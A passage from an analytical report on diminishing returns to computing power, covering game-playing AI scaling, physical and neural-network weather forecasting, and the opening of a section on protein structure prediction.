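| Connect Four and Pentago | Training | 220 |
| Starpilot | Training | 241 |
| Craftax | Training | 224 |

The similar numbers for most of these games are probably a coincidence, since they relate to different kinds of computing power and each group of players has its own rating scale. Neumann and Gros couldn't explain why their slope was less than half the slope for Hex, but suggested that the difference might come from the games themselves or the design of the networks. Jones made his networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only made theirs wider.

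Neumann and Gros mostly kept the default training settings, and they warn that tuning could change their exponents. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that tuning can have a large effect in small language models. They saw no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings at each model size, and they needed 256 combinations to get an accurate law.

To test how far their lines could be extended, Zheng and colleagues also fitted them to training runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations and then trained agents with 10¹⁹. The predicted ratings were about 80 points too high in both games, so the agents gained roughly a sixth less than expected from that hundredfold increase in computing.

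In some games, making a network larger eventually makes it play worse. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found this in checkers and in Oware, a game of capturing seeds. Both games end with few pieces on the board, so the same late positions come up often in training. In Oware, the larger networks predicted these easy positions better but became worse at openings, where good judgment matters more. The researchers think the networks forgot what they had learned about openings, but did not prove this.

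### KataGo and cheaper training

KataGo gives an unusually direct measure of algorithmic progress because Wu could compare it with a program trained on the same type of chip. That program, Facebook's ELF OpenGo, was a reproduction of AlphaZero trained on 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. It was superhuman, having won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is about one-fiftieth of the computation, or 1.7 orders of magnitude less.

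Much of the saving came from getting more information out of each game. A game has only one result, so the value network learns best from many quick games, while the policy network needs long searches. KataGo searched fully on only a quarter of its moves and quickly on the rest, and trained only on the fully searched positions. It also learned to predict which player would own each point at the end. If it misjudged one corner, training could correct that specific error, whereas the result alone would not show where the error was.

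Wu measured the contribution of each of six improvements by repeating the first two days of training without it. KataGo needed between 1.25 and 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength, depending on which one was missing. The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that several of the improvements matter more in longer runs, and that differences in engineering explain some of the remaining gap.

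The factor of 50 probably overstates progress in the field, because ELF's developers were reproducing an existing method and not trying to reduce the computation it required. KataGo needed at most a tenth as much computation as Leela Zero, a volunteer project. Some of the gain is also specific to Go. Predictions of ownership and score, together with inputs designed for the game, account for a factor of about 2.6. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* cautions that the way KataGo divides computation between quick and full searches may not suit chess.

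### What a controlled experiment adds

Jones's agents make it possible to separate the effects of computing power used in training and in play, which the historical record of Go does not. If someone plotted the agents as Thompson, Ge and Manso plotted Go programs, using only the machine's computing power during play, two snapshots of the same network from early and late in training would have the same computing power but could be more than a thousand points apart. A regression would leave that whole difference unexplained, even though additional training compute was its only cause. Unrecorded training compute may likewise account for some of the 51 percent that the Go regression leaves unexplained.

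Jones also kept the method fixed, so his 500 points per tenfold increase in computation include no gains from new algorithms, unlike the historical slopes for chess and Go. Measuring how much more computation a harder version of the same problem takes required an experiment, because Go has been played on the same 19×19 board throughout.

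## Weather forecasts from physical simulation

Meteorologists can change the size of their problem, much as Jones did with Hex boards, by adjusting the grid spacing in their simulations of the atmosphere, and they have recorded their errors for decades. The physics of the atmosphere also offers an explanation of why returns to computing power diminish, which Go and chess records can't provide.

### The cost of a finer grid

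A forecast model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores a few numbers for each, such as temperature, humidity and wind. It uses the laws of physics to calculate how those numbers change over a short time step, then repeats the calculation from the new values until it reaches the end of the forecast. *Today's weather forecast* (Bauer, 2016) gives the approximate size of the model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A grid with 10-kilometer spacing needs 5 million points to cover the globe. With 100 vertical levels and 10 variables, the model has 5 billion numbers. ECMWF needed about 10,000 processors to complete a ten-day forecast in an hour.

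Halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions produces eight times as many cells. It also requires a shorter time step, because the calculation becomes unstable if air or waves can cross much more than one cell in a single step. The forecast therefore needs about twice as many steps, and the work grows 16-fold, or eightfold if the number of vertical levels stays the same.

| Horizontal spacing | Work with the same vertical levels | Work with vertical spacing reduced equally |
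|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 1 | 1 |
| 5 km | 8 | 16 |
| 2.5 km | 64 | 256 |
| 1 km | 1,000 | 10,000 |

A tenfold increase in computing power therefore allows a horizontal grid about 2.2 times finer. ECMWF refined its grid spacing from 210 kilometers in 1979 to 9 kilometers in 2016, which by this arithmetic multiplied the computation by about 13,000, or 4.1 tenfold increases, not counting any added vertical levels.

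Bauer describes a future model with 1-kilometer spacing, 200 levels and perhaps 100 variables, which would hold 2,000 times as many numbers at each time step. The finer grid would also need about ten times as many steps, so the total increase in computing power would be closer to 20,000 times. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* cites the increase as 2,000 times, which leaves out the extra steps.

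With a grid spacing of 10 kilometers, a model can't represent small and medium-sized storms individually and has to estimate their average effect with simplified formulas. At 1 kilometer it can represent most clouds directly. This should improve forecasts, but Bauer warns that it may not at first. Errors from different parts of a model combine in ways that are hard to separate, and changing the spacing changes these errors, which can easily make forecasts worse until developers adjust the formulas. Processors also have to exchange more data as the grid becomes finer, so doubling the number of processors doesn't double the work they do.

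### Starting conditions and ensembles

A simulation must start from the state of the whole atmosphere, but instruments measure only part of it. Forecasting centers fill the gaps by data assimilation, which corrects a short forecast from a few hours earlier toward the new observations. According to Bauer, assimilation takes as much computation as the forecast itself.

The result still contains errors, so centers also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Düben explains in *Ensemble forecasts at ECMWF in the present and future* that ECMWF repeats the data assimilation with variations, then adds small changes to produce 50 forecasts. Running all 50 takes 50 times as much computing as running one at the same resolution. Thompson, Ge and Manso put the usual multiplier at 50 to 100.

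Averaging an ensemble removes details on which its members disagree, but the benefit soon levels off. Suppose the real weather behaves like one more member, and the members scatter around their long-run average with variance σ². The expected squared error of an average of N members is then

σ² (1 + 1/N)

If the real weather behaves like one more member of an ensemble whose members have variance σ², the expected squared error of the ensemble average is 2σ² for a single forecast, 1.1σ² for ten and 1.02σ² for 50. Going from 50 members to 100 lowers the typical error by only about 0.5 percent. Larger ensembles are more useful for estimating the chance of rare events, since the smallest probability above zero that 50 members can give is 2 percent. A record of temperature errors doesn't measure this benefit.

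### Chaos and the predictability limit

The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that two nearly identical states grow apart until they are no more alike than two unrelated days of the same season. While the difference is small, it grows roughly exponentially. If it doubles every d days, an initial error e₀ becomes, after t days,

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/d)

A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some level E. This happens after

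T = d × log₂(E / e₀)

days. If d is 1.5 and E is 64 times the initial error, the forecast is useful for 9 days. Halving the initial error extends it to 10.5 days, and halving it again extends it to 12. Each halving adds 1.5 days and each tenfold reduction adds 5.

If each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the initial error by the same factor, it also adds the same number of days to the forecast. The initial error then follows a power law in computing power, while the length of the forecast grows with the logarithm of computing power. Bauer reports that forecasts have improved by about a day per decade. If errors double every 1.5 days, a one-day gain is equivalent to a 37 percent cut in the initial error.

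The prevailing view is that T has an upper limit, although the formula does not set one. Errors in small features, such as individual thunderstorms, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems and then spread to larger scales. Each halving of an already small error therefore adds less time than the last. If the first halving added 1.5 days and each later one added two-thirds as much as the previous one, an unlimited number of halvings would add only 4.5 days in total.

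*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit on weather prediction to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, although Edward Lorenz usually gets the credit. Errors doubled every five days in the early global model that the report described. In more recent simulations that the paper reviews, the limit is about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

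*The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* tested how much more accurate starting conditions could improve forecasts. It used 12 real cases and reduced the initial uncertainty in steps to 0.1 percent of its current level, assuming a perfect model. Forecasts gained four to five days, nearly all of it from the first 90 percent reduction, which implies that errors in that range doubled every 1.2 to 1.5 days. If smaller errors had doubled at the same rate, the remaining hundredfold reduction would have added another eight to ten days, so the experiment supports a finite limit to how far ahead weather can be predicted. However, it used a 40-kilometer grid and represented the growth of errors from storms with a random scheme.

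Other estimates from the same research community are similar. Craig and Selz put the limit about one week beyond current forecasts in *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, and see the most room for improvement in data assimilation. Their colleague Michael Riemer puts the maximum at 14 days in the University of Mainz's *The limits of weather forecasting*.

### Testing the limit with a trained model

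Vonich and Hakim challenged this view with GraphCast, a weather model that is trained on past weather and does not solve physical equations. They started it from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, and repeated this many times.

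Adjusting the starting conditions cut the mean squared error at ten days by an average of 86 percent across 732 starting times in 2020, and by at least 77 percent in every case. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted over 32 days, some skill remained until day 33. Nobody can use the method for a real forecast, because it requires knowing the future weather. But Vonich and Hakim reason that if small-scale chaos destroyed all skill within two weeks, no starting conditions should have worked so well.

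The adjustments reduced squared error at four days by 62 percent in GraphCast but by only 21 percent in Pangu-Weather, a second trained model. Many of them therefore probably compensated for faults specific to GraphCast.

A follow-up makes the 30-day result harder to interpret. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting conditions fixed and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 forecasts. A correction with about 90,000 adjustable numbers also reduced the ten-day error by 86 percent. A close match to past weather therefore doesn't show that the starting conditions became more accurate.

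Vonich and Hakim then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. With this restriction, the new starting conditions alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31 percent, down from 79 percent without it. Pangu-Weather's improvement rose from 14 to 21 percent. Vonich and Hakim now say they can't tell where meaningful correction ends and overfitting begins. Their work is weak evidence against a two-week limit, especially since GraphCast's grid was too coarse to represent the storms that are supposed to cause the limit.

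### The US temperature record

Thompson, Ge and Manso compared US temperature forecasts with the computing power of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), measured as the operations per second of its whole system. The average error three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Their regressions give similar slopes for forecasts of different lengths:

| Days ahead | Fall in error per tenfold step (°F) | R-squared | Typical distance from the line (°F) | Observations |
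|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 22 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 18 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 18 |

Computing power accounts for 73 to 94 percent of the variation. The lower values for six- and seven-day forecasts probably reflect shorter records, because the slopes and the scatter around the line hardly change. The Weather Prediction Center began making six- and seven-day forecasts only in 1998, according to its *Annual Mean Absolute Error Charts*. Judging by the observation counts, only about four of the 22 observations for shorter forecasts come from before 1998, but those four probably have a large influence on the fit.

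In the researchers' fitted trend, NOAA's computing power grew by 0.18 tenfold steps a year, or 8.1 steps over 45 years. At 0.33°F per step, that implies a 2.7°F fall in forecast error, close to the actual 2.8°F. The researchers also give slightly different growth figures, which imply falls of between 2.5 and 2.9°F. The agreement confirms the arithmetic, but because both trends are steady, it is not evidence that more computing power reduced the error. When the researchers compared changes between observations, only the relationship for three-day forecasts remained statistically significant.

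Starting from an error of 3.0°F, the straight line would reach zero after nine more tenfold increases in computing power, but chaos in the atmosphere makes a perfect forecast impossible. The researchers' power law fits the three-day data almost as well, with an R-squared of 0.92. Under the power law, each tenfold increase removes about 8 percent of the remaining error, so nine more would only cut the error roughly in half.

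The forecasts in the record were also made by human forecasters, who combine several models and edit the result, as Novak, Bailey and colleagues explain in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*. ECMWF's model became reliably available to the forecasters by 2008. Any improvement it brought would appear in the US record, although it ran on computers in Europe that don't count toward NOAA's capacity.

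Statistical correction also made forecasts more accurate. Forecasters have long used equations fitted to past errors to turn a model's output into local temperatures, and the center changed these equations several times. Novak and colleagues found that in 2012, a corrected average of ECMWF's ensemble was more accurate than the human forecasts five to seven days ahead. ESRL/PSD, a NOAA research group, reran one fixed model for every day since 1979 and used its past errors to correct new forecasts. With this correction, the old model outperformed newer, uncorrected versions. The reruns take a lot of computation, but they improve accuracy without changing the model.

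Whole-system capacity is also an imperfect measure of the computation behind a forecast. At ECMWF, a quarter of the supercomputer's available resources goes to member and cooperating states, and the center keeps spare capacity for urgent reruns, according to *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* (Modigliani, Palkovič and colleagues, 2026). This wouldn't affect a slope if the share used for forecasts stayed constant. Thompson, Ge and Manso believe the share was roughly constant at NOAA, because practitioners told them that the time allowed for each calculation had been quite stable.

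### Observations, assimilation and model physics

*Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system* (Källén and Magnusson, 2013) estimates how much better models, better data assimilation and more observations each contributed to 30 years of progress. To isolate the effect of observations, it uses forecasts from ERA-Interim, a reanalysis that kept the same model and assimilation method throughout. The paper found that model improvements contributed most and additional observations least, and that starting conditions made a large contribution around 2000. But satellites were already in use at the start of the period, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of introducing them.

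These categories don't isolate the effect of computing power. Model improvements include finer grids, which need more computation, and better physical formulas, which may not. Data assimilation also needs a lot of computation, and without assimilation a center could make little use of satellite data. Bell and Hersbach (2026) attribute the improvement in reanalyses mainly to a better forecasting system and greater computing power together.

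Some improvements depend more on information than on computing power. In November 2024 ECMWF began using temperature measurements from two meters above the ground to set the starting conditions for its forecasts. Forecasts of temperature and wind near the surface improved substantially, especially in the northern winter, according to AlphaGalileo's *Forecast upgrade improves wind and temperature predictions*. The same upgrade changed other parts of the system, so the new measurements may not account for all of the improvement.

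Weather is also harder to predict in some periods than in others. Haiden, Janousek and Hersbach's *ERA5 aids in forecast performance monitoring* describes how ECMWF has used ERA-Interim, a fixed system, as a control. When its forecasts get worse, the weather was probably harder to predict. The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) kept two old models running, from about 1995 and 2006, and the scores of both fell after 2010. A current model whose score stayed level in those years may therefore have improved. In 2013 ECMWF investigated why its own scores had stopped rising even though tests of each upgrade showed gains. However, an old system can't use some new observations, so its scores may also fall for that reason.

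### Resolution alone and kilometer-scale models

Some years are easier to forecast than others, so forecasting systems are best compared on the same past weather. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* reports that forecasts started from ERA5 remained skillful for up to one day longer than those started from ERA-Interim. ERA5 has a 31-kilometer grid, compared with 80 kilometers for ERA-Interim. By the earlier arithmetic, the finer grid takes about 17 times the computation, or 1.2 tenfold steps, not counting the extra levels. If the finer grid had produced the whole gain, each tenfold step would have added about 0.8 days. The true figure is probably lower, because ERA5 also benefited from ten years of work on model physics and data assimilation.

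Destination Earth, a European program, offers a more direct comparison. ECMWF runs its model at 4.4 kilometers for the program, and reports in its newsletter that this version scores higher than the standard one. If the standard grid is 9 kilometers, the finer version needs about nine times the computation. The 2024 upgrade also appears to have helped the finer version more, at least in the upper air. Better methods also helped more at larger scales in Stockfish and in language models. Because the gain from better methods can depend on resolution, it is difficult to assign resolution a fixed share of the progress.

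Changing only the grid wouldn't be an entirely fair test. A model's physical formulas and stabilizing filters suit a particular grid spacing, and Bauer explains that developers have to adjust them when the spacing changes. An experiment that skipped those adjustments would probably understate what a finer grid can do, but one that included them would no longer measure the effect of computing power alone.

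Global models with a grid spacing of about 5 kilometers can now run fast enough for daily forecasting. In September 2026, the company Sugon and a center of the China Meteorological Administration announced that a Chinese physical model had completed a ten-day global forecast at 5 kilometers within an hour, according to Xinhua's *China's AI supercluster completes 10-day global forecast in under an hour* (2026). This matches the speed of ECMWF's 2016 forecast with half the grid spacing. The reported speed is not evidence that the forecasts were more accurate.

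Reducing the grid spacing from 5 kilometers to 1 while keeping the same vertical levels would multiply the work by 125, or 2.1 tenfold steps. NOAA's computing power would take nearly 12 years to grow that much at its historical rate of 0.18 steps a year. Running an ensemble of 50 such forecasts would require another 1.7 steps, or more than nine additional years, even if processors could share the work without loss.

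## Weather forecasts from trained AI models

Weather agencies now also make forecasts with neural networks. Developers train a network on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. The trained network uses a small fraction of the computing power needed to simulate the atmosphere with a physical model, and its forecasts are more accurate on many measures.

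### Learning from a reanalysis

A network needs complete snapshots of the atmosphere to learn from, so most global models train on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis. ECMWF made ERA5 by running the physical model it had used for forecasts in 2016 over decades of old observations, in 12-hour windows (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). In each window, a method called 4D-Var adjusts the starting state until the simulated weather fits the observations.

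*On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup. Each hourly snapshot has 71 values, such as temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels, for each of about a million grid points, or 74 million numbers in total. The years 1979 to 2016 provide about 333,000 snapshots.

In training, the network receives one snapshot and predicts the weather six hours later. The loss is the average squared difference between the prediction and ERA5, after scaling each variable by its usual variation so that pressures and temperatures count equally. The training program calculates how each parameter affects the loss, adjusts all of them slightly to reduce it, and repeats this thousands of times. To forecast further ahead, the network takes its own output as the next input:

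x(t + 6 hours) = F(x(t))

Here x is the state of the atmosphere and F is the network. Forty applications of F give a ten-day forecast.

Errors build up because the network's own output is less accurate than the snapshots it trained on. Developers often finish by training the network over several steps in a row, up to 12 for GraphCast. This lowers the error at long range but blurs the forecast. If a storm could end up in either of two places, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error shows a weak storm in both.

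A blurred forecast resembles the average of an ensemble. The formula for ensembles gives the average of many members a typical error up to 29 percent lower than a single member's. A network can therefore beat a single physical forecast partly by blurring, which adds no information about the weather. Comparing one ensemble with another largely avoids this problem.

### The cost of one forecast

A network can take six-hour steps because it learns to predict the total change over that time, while a physical model needs short steps to stay stable. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, whereas a physical model with ten-minute steps would need 1,440. Subramanian and colleagues estimate that GraphCast performs about 3 × 10¹³ operations per step, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ for ten days. One of their networks, with 204 million parameters, makes a ten-day forecast in 32 seconds on a single GPU.

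NOAA began using a trained model called AIGFS in December 2025. It produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3 percent of the computing resources of the agency's physical model, the GFS, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025). But AIGFS has a coarser grid. *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives its spacing as a quarter of a degree, or about 28 kilometers, compared with 13 kilometers for the GFS. Running the GFS at 28 kilometers would cut its computation about tenfold.

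NOAA also has a trained ensemble, AIGEFS, which needs about 9 percent of the computing resources of the physical ensemble at the same resolution. ECMWF (2025) reports that its trained ensemble, AIFS ENS, uses about 1,000 times less energy than its physical system. Part of that saving also comes from a coarser grid. The last column of the table removes this effect, using the rule that computation grows with the cube of the horizontal resolution.

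| Trained system | Reported saving | Grid spacing, trained and physical | Saving at equal grid spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGFS | 330-fold (computing) | 28 km and 13 km | about 33-fold |
| AIGEFS | 11-fold (computing) | equal | 11-fold |
| AIFS ENS | 1,000-fold (energy) | 31 km and 9 km | about 24-fold |

The adjusted figures are rough, because energy use is not the same as the number of operations and trained models usually have fewer vertical levels. They still suggest that the network itself saves a factor of about 10 to 30 and the coarser grid accounts for the rest.

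### Training and starting conditions

These savings do not count the computing used for training, as NOAA's Kleist told CBS News. Subramanian and colleagues estimate that training GraphCast took about 10²¹ operations, roughly the number it needs to make 840,000 ten-day forecasts.

A later 204-million-parameter network is about as accurate as GraphCast but took a twelfth as many operations to train. Its main training run lasted about six hours on 32 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours, enough for the trained network to make about 21,600 ten-day forecasts. An agency that ran a 50-member ensemble four times a day would make that many in 108 days. If each forecast replaced a simulation that used 30 times as much computing, the agency would take about four days to save as much computing as the main training run used.

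Experiments take far more computing than a single successful run. Subramanian and colleagues used about 4,000 GPU-hours for their main scaling experiments, 2,000 for tuning and 5,000 for their largest network. A larger comparison in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used more than 430,000 GPU-hours. Agencies can avoid much of this computing by building on published models, as NOAA did when it made AIGFS by training GraphCast further on its own data.

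Trained AI weather models still depend on physical simulation. Every network trained on ERA5 relies on the simulations used to produce it, and ECMWF still uses a physical model in the data assimilation that gives AIFS ENS its starting conditions. Assimilation takes about as much computation as a single forecast, so a center that replaced only that forecast with a network would save at most about half of the total computation. It would save a larger share with an ensemble, because the network would replace 50 forecasts.

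### Five designs compared

Yu and colleagues trained five published designs on the same ERA5 data and fitted a power law to each:

L = α D^(−β)

L is the loss and D is the amount of data the network has processed, including repeats of the same snapshot. The exponent β therefore measures the return to longer training. For a network of fixed size, processing ten times the data takes ten times the computation.

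The loss is a squared error, so the typical error in degrees or meters per second falls more slowly than the loss. With Aurora's exponent of 0.51, ten times as much data divides the loss by 3.2 but the typical error by only 1.8.

| Design | Exponent β | Fall in loss from ten times the data | Fall in typical error | Share of the GPU's peak speed used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 0.51 | 69% | 44% | 37% |
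| AIFS | 0.46 | 65% | 41% | 1.7% |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.43 | 63% | 39% | 0.3% |
| GraphCast | 0.36 | 56% | 34% | 1.0% |
| SFNO | 0.34 | 54% | 32% | 0.02% |

The last column shows why counting operations can mislead. GraphCast reached a lower loss than other designs with the same number of parameters, but most of its running time goes to moving data through memory. Aurora used about 36 times as much of the hardware's capacity as GraphCast did. The figures for Pangu-Weather and SFNO are low mainly because data loaded slowly, which better engineering could fix.

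The best design also depended on the variable. Aurora was best at predicting wind near the surface, while GraphCast was best for temperature. In every design, a wide network with few layers did better than a narrow one with many. GraphCast and SFNO worked well with only one layer, so Yu and colleagues suggested that a nearly linear calculation can approximate six hours of weather.

These exponents probably overstate the long-run return. A network of fixed size improves fastest early in training, and training for most of these networks stopped before they had processed enough data for their size. According to Subramanian and colleagues, the runs reached only about 10¹⁸ operations and did not complete one full pass through the data.

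### Where the scaling law broke down

Subramanian and colleagues measured returns over a wider range of computing budgets and increased the network's size with the budget. They trained 15 networks, with 0.7 million to 457 million parameters, on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. For each budget, they compared small networks trained for a long time with large ones trained briefly, and estimated which size would give the lowest loss.

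The lowest loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.217), where C is the number of training operations. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore cut the loss by 39 percent and the typical error by 22 percent. Pressure forecasts improved faster than average, and humidity forecasts generally improved more slowly. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that pressure is easier to forecast because it varies smoothly from place to place, but they did not test this.

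They then tested the law by training two larger networks, using 5 and 37.5 times as much computation as the largest training run in the fit. The third column shows the losses expected from applying the law's exponent to another of their networks, which had a loss of 0.0068 at 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Training operations | Parameters | Loss implied by the exponent | Measured loss | Passes through the data |
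|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁰ | 385 million | 0.0041 | about 0.005 | 6 |
| 2.25 × 10²¹ | 1.24 billion | 0.0027 | about 0.005 | 14 |

In both runs, the loss leveled off before reaching the value that the law predicted, and the larger run gained almost nothing from 7.5 times as much computation. On the snapshots used for training, however, the loss came close to the prediction. The networks were fitting details of past weather that didn't help with a year they hadn't seen. Subramanian and colleagues consider the limited amount of data the most likely cause. They tried a standard remedy, stronger regularization, which discourages a network from memorizing its examples. This narrowed the gap between the losses on training data and new weather, but the loss on new weather leveled off even higher, near 0.006. They didn't fully tune the largest network because of the computation required, so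 better settings might still have helped.

More data of the same kind would be hard to get. The training set covers 38 years, and one more year adds less than 3 percent. Collecting ten times as much real weather data would take another 342 years. Earlier decades of reanalysis would help a little, but they are based on fewer observations. Developers could also use finer grids, data from other Earth sciences or simulated weather.

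### Returns at longer range

The scaling law describes only six-hour forecasts. Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026), in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*, used the same training design but measured errors up to ten days ahead, on weather from 2018 to 2022. They fitted a separate power law linking typical error to training compute at each forecast range.

The exponent moved toward zero as the forecast range grew, so more training reduced the error at ten days by a much smaller percentage than the error at six hours. The power law fitted almost perfectly at six hours and worst at about eight days. It also failed for some variables, such as north-south wind near the surface, even when the average over all variables followed it closely.

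Chaos probably explains part of this. While errors are small and growing exponentially, a 22 percent cut at the start stays at 22 percent. Near the predictability limit, a better network can't reduce the errors much. Kiefer and colleagues didn't separate the effect of chaos from faults in the networks, which they had trained only to predict one step ahead.

### Tropical cyclones

The largest reported gain in skill is for tropical cyclones, called hurricanes in the Atlantic. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its cyclone model predicts a storm three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. At the pace of the past 20 years, that gain would have taken about a decade. The three-day forecasts are off by around 100 kilometers in a storm's position and 11 knots in its strongest wind.

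The comparison of wind strength somewhat favors the new model, because its forecast is the average of an ensemble, while the specialized storm models make single forecasts. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that averaging cancels noise and gives an ensemble a systematic advantage. The comparison of storm tracks doesn't have this problem, because it is mainly with ECMWF's ensemble.

Google DeepMind's model predicts a storm's strength using a 28-kilometer grid. Forecasters had thought that predicting strength required a very fine grid, because the strongest winds blow close to the storm's center. The developers trained the model on records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as on global weather, and it predicts the strongest wind directly as a single number. This may be why it doesn't need to represent the center in detail, but Google DeepMind calls the reason an open question.

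Other trained models predict the tracks of tropical cyclones well but not their strength. Wang and colleagues found that AIGFS improved track forecasts five to six days ahead but made strength forecasts somewhat worse. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, write that AI models persistently tend to underestimate the strength of storms.

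Google DeepMind says its model also helped forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center predict in 2025 that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica, but one storm is weak evidence of the model's skill.

Because its model needs little computing power, DeepMind has also been able to increase its ensemble from 50 members to 1,000. One 15-day forecast takes about a minute on one TPU, so 256 TPUs can produce most of the larger ensemble in about four minutes. The extra members mainly help forecast rare events, such as the sudden strengthening of a storm.

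### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Physical models still do better than AI models when the weather goes beyond anything in the training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared ECMWF's physical model with versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on record-breaking weather. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same variable, place and month. The comparison covered thousands of these records, according to *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026).

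The physical model had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. An earlier version of the study, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), reports that the trained models also predicted records too rarely and made them too mild. The frequency matters because a test limited to days when a record occurred would favor a model that predicts extremes too often.

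A physical model calculates record temperatures with the same equations it uses for ordinary ones, but a neural network has no training examples of temperatures beyond the record. Training it to minimize average error also does little to encourage extreme forecasts. The average loss tracked by a scaling law could therefore keep falling without forecasts of the most dangerous days improving.

The networks in this test date from 2023 or earlier and make single forecasts, so the result may not apply to newer ensemble models. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (2026) lists several possible remedies, including training on simulated extremes and combining networks with physical models. For ordinary weather, NOAA already runs a hybrid ensemble of 31 physical and 31 trained forecasts, which according to Wang and colleagues predicts all the major atmospheric variables better than either set alone.

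### One large step and a new curve

Trained models have greatly reduced the computing needed for a forecast, but they still show diminishing returns. NOAA's 330-fold reduction equals 2.5 tenfold steps, or about 14 years of growth in the agency's computing power at its historical rate. The 11-fold reduction at equal resolution equals about one step, or just under six years of growth. An agency gets this reduction only once, when it replaces a simulation with a network.

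Further improvement then follows a new curve that doesn't look much steeper than the old one. If errors double every 1.5 days, the 22 percent cut from a tenfold step in training compute extends a forecast by about half a day. Physical forecasts have gained about a day per decade, and NOAA's computing power grew by 1.8 tenfold steps in a decade, so they also gained about half a day per step. The close match is partly luck, because one figure is based on training operations and the other on a machine's capacity. Half a day is optimistic for trained models, since the benefit shrinks at longer range and the curve flattened once the networks had trained on ERA5 several times over.

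Better methods could still bring more large improvements. About three years after GraphCast, Subramanian and colleagues matched it with a twelfth of the training operations, and DeepMind gained a day of warning partly by adding storm records that other models had not used. Agencies could also use what they save to produce finer reanalyses or simulated extremes for training. Both require physical simulation, so progress in trained models may again depend on the computing power needed for a finer grid.

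## Predicting the structure of proteins

Biologists have also largely replaced simulation with trained networks, and the change raised accuracy much more than it did in weather forecasting. The protein networks are trained mainly on structures measured in the laboratory, while the weather networks are trained on a partly simulated record.

### The task, the score and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long. After a cell makes the chain, the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein binds to and does. The sequence is easy to read, but measuring the shape is slow because scientists must crystallize the protein and scatter X-rays from it, image many frozen copies with an electron microscope, or use nuclear magnetic resonance. Structure prediction means calculating the shape from the sequence.

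A program can't find a protein's structure by trying every possible shape. Thompson, Ge and Manso cite an estimate that a moderate-sized protein has 10³⁰⁰ possible configurations. Checking them all at 10¹⁸ a second would take 10²⁸² seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

The usual measure of accuracy is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A scoring program lays the predicted shape over the measured one and counts how many amino acids land close to their true positions:

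GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids predicted to within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a meter) of their measured positions, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. Neighboring amino acids in a chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart. If a prediction places 40 percent within 1 ångström, 60 percent within 2, 80 percent within 4 and 96 percent within 8, its score is the average, 69. The score reaches 100 once every amino acid is within 1 ångström, and further improvements don't change it.

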